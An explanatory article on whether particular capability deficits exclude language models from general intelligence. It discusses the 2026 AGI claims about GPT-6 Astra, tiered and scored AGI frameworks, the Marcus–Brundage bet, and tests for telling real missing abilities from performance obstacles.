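# Which capability deficits, if any, rule language models out of general intelligence?

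## General-intelligence tiers and the claim that a weakness can rule a system out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and competence of human cognition. Researchers have not agreed on how broad such a system must be or which humans it must match. Some therefore grade systems on tiers, so that a system can count as general and still be poor at much of what it does. Others think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not belong on any of these tiers because they lack something essential to general intelligence that strength elsewhere cannot make up for.

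The disagreement became a public quarrel in September 2026. On September 3 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*).

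Critics responded by pointing to things the model could not do, or probably could not do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had used Astra and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and had no creative spark.

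Neither side had much of a standard for judging AGI. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold of evidence behind Brockman's and Huang's statements. This is slightly unfair to Brockman on the definition, since The Next Web reports that he relied on OpenAI's phrase for AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. But that phrase doesn't provide a test, and Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it meant and what the systems had to be smarter at. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that his September post left out this benchmark.

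So the society supplied its own measures. It reviewed tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Astra's record on these tests is patchy. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

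The society also raised the problem of what exactly is being tested. Within the same few days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Anyone who credits "the AI" with both feats is describing a company's collection of systems, but whether Astra is general depends on what Astra itself can do.

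### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how probable each continuation is. Developers set the weights by training. They have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A model predicts the next token of a chemistry textbook or a bug report better if its weights capture something about chemistry or software, so training pushes the model to learn more than grammar. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Many current models also take images as input and write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer.

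A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so conversations with users don't change them. In any one conversation, the model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in front of it, up to a maximum length called the context window. Text outside the window, such as last week's conversation or the opening chapters of a document that no longer fits, has no effect on the output unless something puts it back.

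The harness, the software around the model, determines which tools the model can use and what it retains from one request to the next. A developer can also use a harness to turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a program to run, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then writes its next command, and the loop continues until the job is done or the budget runs out. The harness can also save the model's notes to a file and reload them later, which is how agents carry information past the end of the context window. Brockman told Stratechery that this method had gone much further than he would have thought reasonable.

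A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same Astra weights scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. "Language model" can mean either the weights alone or the weights together with their harness, and a weakness of the weights alone may be absent when the harness is added.

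### The Levels of AGI scheme

The best-known tiers come from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper calls a system narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill.

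| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | computing with humans in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | not yet achieved |
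| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To qualify for a general tier, a system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. A 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso," but did not change the thresholds.

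Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a system need not think as people do or be conscious. Physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. A system also doesn't need to be in use anywhere, as long as someone has demonstrated the ability. The researchers do require metacognition, and call the abilities to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a human for help "key prerequisites" for generality.

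"Levels of AGI" does not supply a list of tasks or a pass rate. It offers only the guess that the required share of tasks will be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. It also says that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Read strictly, this would let a critic with one good counterexample deny a system any level at all. The paper clearly does not apply the rule that strictly. It places the chatbots of 2023 in the lowest general tier, "Emerging AGI" (Level 1), while saying in the same passage that they were weak at mathematics and at getting facts right. It also rejects the claim that such chatbots had already reached AGI without qualification, because a model that is not reliably correct is not yet performant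 enough. Their unreliability kept them out of Level 2 but not Level 1.

Later frameworks score separate cognitive abilities in more detail. They include *A Definition of AGI*, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The 2023 tiers are still useful for understanding the September dispute, though, because Morris and colleagues used them to classify other people's definitions. They placed the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already general, at Emerging AGI. They thought many older definitions fitted Competent AGI best, and they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional AGI. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language," while Walsh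 doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. The two could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they mean different tiers.

Many apparent denials that AGI has arrived are also claims about the level the models have reached. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of the well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI." The standard itself can rise. The Marcus–Brundage list includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several items on the list look more like superintelligence than AGI.

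### The argument from a missing ability

The stronger claim is that language models fit no general tier, the lowest included. Low scores alone will not easily support it. Level 1 requires only that a system equal or slightly beat an unskilled human over most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and on most written tasks an unskilled human is not much competition for Astra. A critic who wants to keep such a system off the bottom rung has to say that the scores, however good, are not evidence of the right kind of thing. The argument then takes this form:

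1. General intelligence requires X.
2. Language models lack X.
3. Therefore language models are not generally intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus come close to claiming that a lack of real-world flexibility rules a system out of general intelligence. They say this flexibility has always been central to the idea of general intelligence, and that people wrongly infer it from benchmark scores. Under the heading that statistical approximation is not general intelligence, they treat the gap between the two as a difference in kind.

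Critics most often rule language models out of general intelligence for a weakness in one of five areas. The first is factual reliability, because language models state falsehoods as if they were true. The second is coherence over long tasks, where an agent may lose track of its goal or compound its errors. The third is lasting memory, since fixed weights keep nothing from one conversation to the next. The fourth is the ability to handle altered or new problems, which a model would lack if its successes came from having seen similar problems in training. The fifth is physical competence, since language models have no bodies. Marcus once proposed working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen as a test of AGI.

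The argument that general intelligence requires X, that language models lack X, and that they therefore lack general intelligence is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is a claim about what general intelligence is. Experiments on language models can't settle it, but it becomes harder to defend if people whom everyone counts as intelligent turn out to lack X. The second premise is empirical, and the next model release could make it false. It is also ambiguous, because "language models lack X" could mean that current models lack X or that nothing built this way could ever have it, which is far harder to show. It also matters whether the claim is about the model's weights alone or an agent with its harness and notes.

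X also has to mean the same thing in both premises. The argument fails if it uses a modest X to defend the first premise and a demanding one to defend the second. For example, most people would accept that a general intelligence must be right about ordinary matters reasonably often. It is easy to show that models are sometimes wrong, but that doesn't prove they fail this requirement, because a system can be sometimes wrong and still be right reasonably often.

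The five candidate deficits are disputed on different grounds. With physical competence, the dispute is nearly always over whether general intelligence requires it. Nobody thinks a text predictor has it, but Morris and colleagues deny that a general intelligence needs it. With altered and new problems, the dispute is mostly over whether current models can solve them or only repeat memorized solutions. Hardly anyone would call a system general if it could only repeat what it had memorized. With memory, people dispute both whether general intelligence requires it and whether current models lack it. *A Definition of AGI* names long-term memory storage as a critical deficit of current systems, whereas Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, so long as the system learns from its user and adapts.

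Some critics set requirements for how a system acquires its abilities. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet to learn what it knows. Anyone who judges systems by abilities alone, as Morris and colleagues do, will reject that requirement regardless of any test results. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, Brockman and Huang have no basis for announcing that AGI has arrived, but critics also have no basis for claiming that general intelligence requires a particular ability or way of learning, since that claim needs a stable definition too.

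## Averages, minimums and thresholds: how a single weakness can decide the tier

After testing a system on several abilities, people who agree on every score can still place it in different tiers because they combine the scores differently. Suppose a system has scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ on tests of n abilities.

Under an averaging rule, the system earns the tier if its mean score reaches a bar T:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≥ T

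When a tier is based on average scores, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Some averages weight the abilities, so that a point in reasoning counts for more than a point in speed.

Under a minimum rule, the lowest score has to reach the bar:

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ T

If a tier requires every score to be at least T, a system with one score below T does not qualify, whatever its other scores are. Anyone who says that a single missing ability rules a system out is applying such a requirement to at least that ability.

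Under a threshold rule, or "enough tasks passed" rule, each ability has a pass mark t, and the system needs at least k passes:

(number of scores with sᵢ ≥ t) ≥ k

A threshold rule requires a system to pass at least k of n tests. If k equals n, this is the same as the minimum rule. If k is smaller, the system can fail n − k tests by any margin. The Levels of AGI scheme, which requires a given standard on most cognitive tasks, is a threshold rule that doesn't specify k.

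### Ten domains and a bar of 100%

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published the most detailed scoring scheme in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The paper's standard for AGI is matching a well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and the level of skill in each. To measure this, it splits cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each.

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, psychologists treat memory as an ability in its own right. Over a century of such work has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction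 and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Around 2000, the publishers of nearly all the major individually administered intelligence tests revised them along these lines.

Hendrycks and his co-authors give the AI adapted versions of the tests that people take. They split each domain's 10 points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. The scheme lists tasks rather than fixed questions, and a person judges whether a system can do each one, so two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

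The bar is 100% because the tasks are meant to be things that well-educated people can often do, so each missing point is a way the system falls short of the reference person. But Hendrycks and his co-authors say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, not merely someone with a college degree. Their sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

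The published percentage is an average, but requiring 100% for AGI makes the test a minimum rule. No domain can earn more than 10 points, so the total reaches 100 only if every domain earns all 10.

The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, next to two imagined systems. System A is perfect in nine domains and has no long-term memory storage. System B gets half marks in every domain.

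| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (new problems) | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
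| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total (%)** | 27 | 57 | 90 | 50 |
| **Lowest score** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Domains with half marks or better** | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

None of the four is an AGI by the scheme's standard. The rules give different results if the bar is set at half marks, a figure chosen only for convenience. GPT-5 passes under the averaging rule, with a mean of 5.7. It fails under the minimum rule because of its zero, and under a threshold rule that requires eight passes because it has only five. System A passes under the averaging and threshold rules but fails under the minimum rule. System B passes under all three, though its total is 40 points below System A's. The minimum rule also gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of zero, although GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's.

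Hendrycks and his co-authors saw this problem with their own total. They describe a system, much like System A, that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing a system's whole profile along with its total.

Averages and minimums both depend on choices that the theory doesn't settle. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's average would fall from 57% to 52%. *A Definition of AGI* gives every domain equal weight to favor breadth, but allows that other weights could be reasonable. The minimum depends on where one draws the lines between domains. If storage and retrieval were a single memory domain, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 there and have no zeros. If the domains were narrower, it would have more zeros, because its retrieval score of 4 combines 4 out of 6 for fluency with 0 out of 4 for avoiding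 hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

In August 2026 the framework's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a 2025 model and can't be used as a score for Astra.

### Percentiles of human performance

Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including the Hendrycks framework, lack robust comparisons with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), they divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

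The reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, who take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions. The AI's score on a faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues consider each faculty separately instead of averaging them. They say that a system below the sample's median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They also say that lagging behind humans on one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is a minimum rule, but they don't use it to assign tiers, and a system that fails it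 could still belong to a lower tier.

Nobody could apply the rule when it was proposed, because a minimum over ten faculties requires a score on all ten. Google's announcement named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation, and offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these and for the best entries overall. A minimum is also more sensitive to measurement error than an average. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in an average, whereas the lowest of ten noisy scores is likely to be one that came out too low, so even a system that was equally good at everything would appear to have a weakest faculty.

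Most adults would not pass this minimum rule either. Half the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so at most half can be above it on all ten, however closely the faculties are related. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, the share above the median on all ten would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one person in a thousand. Abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. If we assume that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5 and that scores follow a bell curve, the share is 1 in 11. The scores then behave like eleven independent random draws, with the eleventh subtracted from each of the other ten. A person is above every median only if the eleventh draw is the lowest, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

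A system that is above the median on all ten faculties is well beyond the typical person. The typical person is good at some things and poor at others, and hardly anybody is at the median on all ten.

A minimum rule that most adults would pass needs a much lower bar. If the bar were the fifth percentile on each faculty, about 60% of people would pass even if scores on the faculties were unrelated, and more would pass if the scores were positively correlated. A bar that low would exclude severe deficits, probably including a complete inability to store new memories, but not mediocre scores.

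### Floors and spread

Burnell and colleagues cite *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which calls AI "jagged" when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human one. Morris and colleagues say that the floor of a system's general capabilities determines its AGI level, even though its strongest capabilities exceed that floor. Requiring a floor across all skills is stricter than requiring a level of performance on most tasks, as the 2023 Levels of AGI paper, also led by Meredith Ringel Morris, did.

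One way to measure jaggedness is to first convert each score into a distance from the human average. If a model scores x on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, its z-score is (x − μ) / σ. Z-scores are then capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting scores. A system that is equally bad at everything gets a J of 0, so J has to be read alongside its overall level of performance.

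Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Lowest | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If the bar is the human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro passes an averaging rule but fails a minimum rule, while Gemini 3 Pro passes both. Two tests are too few to support conclusions about general intelligence, and Morris and colleagues use the numbers only to illustrate the method. But the example does show why they need the cutoff, because computers can be thousands of times better than people at some tasks, and without it one such score could outweigh many failures in an average.

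They also accept that individual people have uneven abilities, which is why they compare models with groups of people. This gives a stable baseline, but a minimum rule built on it holds one system to a standard that few individuals meet.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known threshold rule is the Marcus–Brundage list, which requires eight successes out of ten. It began as a wager, and Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

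They describe four of the tasks as ones that might be expected of ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two more call for expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs, and reliably producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The last four push the limits of the most proficient humans: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translating arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

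The rule is demanding, even though a system can fail any two of the ten tasks and still pass. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would pass only six, and would need two of the remaining four to reach the threshold of eight. An ordinary adult would pass four at most, and hardly anyone alive could pass eight.

A single weakness can also be decisive here, because several tasks depend on the same ability. The film summary must not include anything that didn't happen, the obituaries must be free of obvious hallucinations, and the briefs must not cite invented cases. A system that kept making things up but could do everything else on the list would fail these three tasks and pass the other seven.

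There is no official count of the tasks AI had done by December 2026. A panel of judges will decide, and it may credit a task that no system has attempted if it thinks one could have done it at a modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In a September 2026 post on Astra, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said the number was zero as far as he knew.

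Evidence on some of the tasks has grown stronger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in the benchmark's unfamiliar games. These are small puzzle environments, so the result is suggestive but does not establish competence at "almost any new video game". In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

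This is the strongest case so far for the discovery task, although the task calls for little or no human involvement and Alpoge shares the credit. It also makes the proof-translation task look within reach, but there judges would pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system would have to translate all 20. Generously counting the games, the discovery and the proofs as done would bring the total to three. Current models might manage several of the other seven, such as following a film, but the bet requires a reliability that a few good examples can't demonstrate.

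Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which requires full marks in every domain. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts by shifting the debate from that definition to the ten tasks after Huang's announcement. The two standards do differ. A system with no lasting memory could complete the eight tasks the bet requires but never meet the definition, while a system with the abilities of a highly proficient graduate could meet the definition and fall well short of eight tasks. Marcus could reasonably hold that each standard is a sign of general intelligence, but if he says each is required, he must also say that a system has to meet both.

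### What could justify a minimum rule

Any system that scored 100% on the Hendrycks framework would plausibly be an AGI, since it would be hard to deny that such a system was generally intelligent. But a critic who rules GPT-5 out because of its zero has to assume that every AGI would score 100%, which does not follow.

A minimum rule across all ten domains, with any bar above zero, would deny general intelligence to some people. Someone born deaf would score at or near zero on auditory processing, which covers speech recognition, rhythm and musical judgment, and a blind person would do the same on visual processing. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that hearing and sight are channels into the mind and not part of its intelligence. But this replaces the rule across all ten domains with a claim about particular ones, and the defender must then explain why memory storage, say, is essential.

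Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can't explain why a single weakness should decide the tier, because it rests on factor analysis, which finds the dimensions on which people differ. Factor analysis would miss an essential ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree, and it may pick out abilities that a mind could do without. Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks rejected the demand for completeness altogether in *Nature* in February 2026. They take general intelligence to mean breadth and depth, not perfection or universality, as reported by Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*.

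Caution is another possible reason to judge a system by its worst performance. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, agrees that worst-case performance matters more where one failure could be catastrophic, but thinks that using it to measure progress is nearly the opposite of cautious. By the time a very uneven system's weakest ability reaches the human level, its average and best abilities will be far above that level, so anyone waiting for the minimum to rise would be warned late.

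A better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Coey gives a simple model of why this might be so. If a job consists of steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances at each step. Ten steps at 90% each give about a 35% chance of success, and one step at 0% gives no chance, however good the other nine are. Coey also notes a limit to the argument, which is that if the work can be divided up, a person can take over the steps the AI is bad at.

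Researchers can test whether a zero in one domain does this kind of damage. It doesn't always, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite scoring zero for memory storage. Those are mostly short tasks, however, and the weakness may only show on longer ones. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system unable to plan would struggle with long, multi-step work, and that one with poor social understanding would struggle in complex dealings with people. They note that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

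## Tests for telling a principled disqualifier from a narrow shortfall

Six tests help to judge the argument that a missing ability rules language models out of general intelligence. Necessity, human parity and reach help to judge whether general intelligence requires the ability. Competence, repair and stability help to judge whether language models really lack it, and whether any language model would lack it or only the current ones.

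| Test | Question | Answer that points to a principled disqualifier | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does the concept of general intelligence require the ability? | Yes | Conceptual |
| Human parity | Would the same standard exclude people we call intelligent? | No | Conceptual, with facts about people |
| Reach | Does the lack spoil many kinds of task, or one? | Many | Empirical |
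| Competence | Does the failure show a missing ability, or a bad prompt, format or time limit? | A missing ability | Empirical |
| Repair | Does ordinary further training fix it, or would that take a different kind of system? | A different kind of system | Mostly empirical |
| Stability | Has the weakness persisted as models improved? | Yes | Empirical |

### Does general intelligence require the ability?

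The necessity test for a capability X is to imagine a system that can do everything an intelligent person can do except X, and consider whether it would still be generally intelligent. The test is useful because people easily mistake something that usually accompanies intelligence for part of what intelligence is. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, illustrates this mistake with gold. Gold would still be gold if nobody had ever made jewelry from it, so a definition of gold that mentions jewelry is wrong. In his view, the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning from one proposition to another, while mathematics, language and science only follow from it.

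Independent goals are a hard case. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system must form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, citing the Oracle of Delphi as an example of intelligence without initiative, since it gives accurate answers but only when someone asks. This example won't persuade anyone who thinks the oracle lacks something essential, and no measurement of a language model would settle the disagreement.

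No person is competent in every domain, so the ordinary concept of general intelligence can't require competence in all of them. This is a reason to reject the requirement in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* that a true AGI be general across all domains, including repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food.

The human parity test checks a proposed requirement against people, the only agreed examples of general intelligence. If the requirement would exclude people with paralysis or severe amnesia, its defender has to drop it or explain why people are exempt. The test also guards against a bias that Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "anthropofabulation", in which critics score a nonhuman against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

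The parity test is hard to apply to a system with several weaknesses at once. Some intelligent people cannot form new memories, some cannot move, and some confidently make things up after brain damage, but a person with all three conditions might not be a clear case of general intelligence. A defender of language models who cites a different patient for each weakness therefore hasn't shown that the combination is compatible with general intelligence.

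Feser also resists the comparison by arguing that immaturity or brain damage can block an ability that comes from a person's intelligence without removing the intelligence itself. On that view, we can learn little about a machine that never had an ability from a patient who lacks it. Anyone who judges systems purely by what they can do, as Morris and colleagues do, can't use this reply.

Other critics think parity is too generous to machines. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, notes that models have data, memory and energy that no person has, and suggests comparing them with people on equal resources. The contributor likens the present comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and saying we have achieved flight. The difference in resources may be a good reason to be less impressed by language models,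 but it doesn't rule out intelligence, since a person who had to eat ten times as much as everyone else to think would still be intelligent.

The reach test measures how many kinds of task a weakness impairs, since breadth separates general intelligence from narrow intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data developers can give a model skill without giving it any general capacity to reason. If he is right, an inability to learn new skills impairs far more kinds of task than the lack of any particular skill.

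Blindness affects driving, painting, most sports and much else, but it doesn't make anyone less intelligent. So if a deficit affects many tasks, that is only a reason to suspect that the missing ability is essential to general intelligence. The necessity and parity tests still have to confirm it.

### Do language models really lack it?

Systems can fail at things they are able to do. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Native speakers of English sometimes misspeak or lose track of a long sentence, but these mistakes don't mean that they don't know English.

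Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, wants researchers to distinguish what machines know from how they perform, using a method borrowed from psychologists who study infants and animals. These psychologists remove a suspected obstacle and check whether the failure goes away. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, because they had expected them to fall. The same method can confirm a real difference. Chimpanzees who grow up around English don't learn to speak it, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

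Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that does not assume models know things as people do. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence.

A model can fail a test because the task makes an extra demand. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar. They can ask it which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied," or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also tests whether the model can make explicit judgments about grammar. Unequal preparation has a similar effect. In one study people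 beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Limited computation is another obstacle. A model can fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it may write out its reasoning first. The third obstacle is interference inside the network. Small models trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) can form a general method while answers they memorized earlier still cause errors on new sums.

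Deciding what counts as an obstacle is hard. Models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. A critic can fairly answer that keeping track of positions is part of the puzzle, since people have to do it too. Millière and Rathkopf would settle the matter by looking inside the model to see whether the failure comes from the same parts that produce its successes.

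Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 present a similar difficulty. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, explains that OpenAI's harness let the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests. Whether the lower score reflects a missing ability depends on whether the harness is part of the system.

An imaginative defender can find an excuse for any failure, so we need a standard for judging excuses. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure shows a missing capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that capacity. For example, models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" could be explained by the fact that they receive tokens rather than letters. If an explanation like this is right, the model should succeed once the obstacle is removed. If it still fails, as Nim did, the case for a missing capacity is much stronger.

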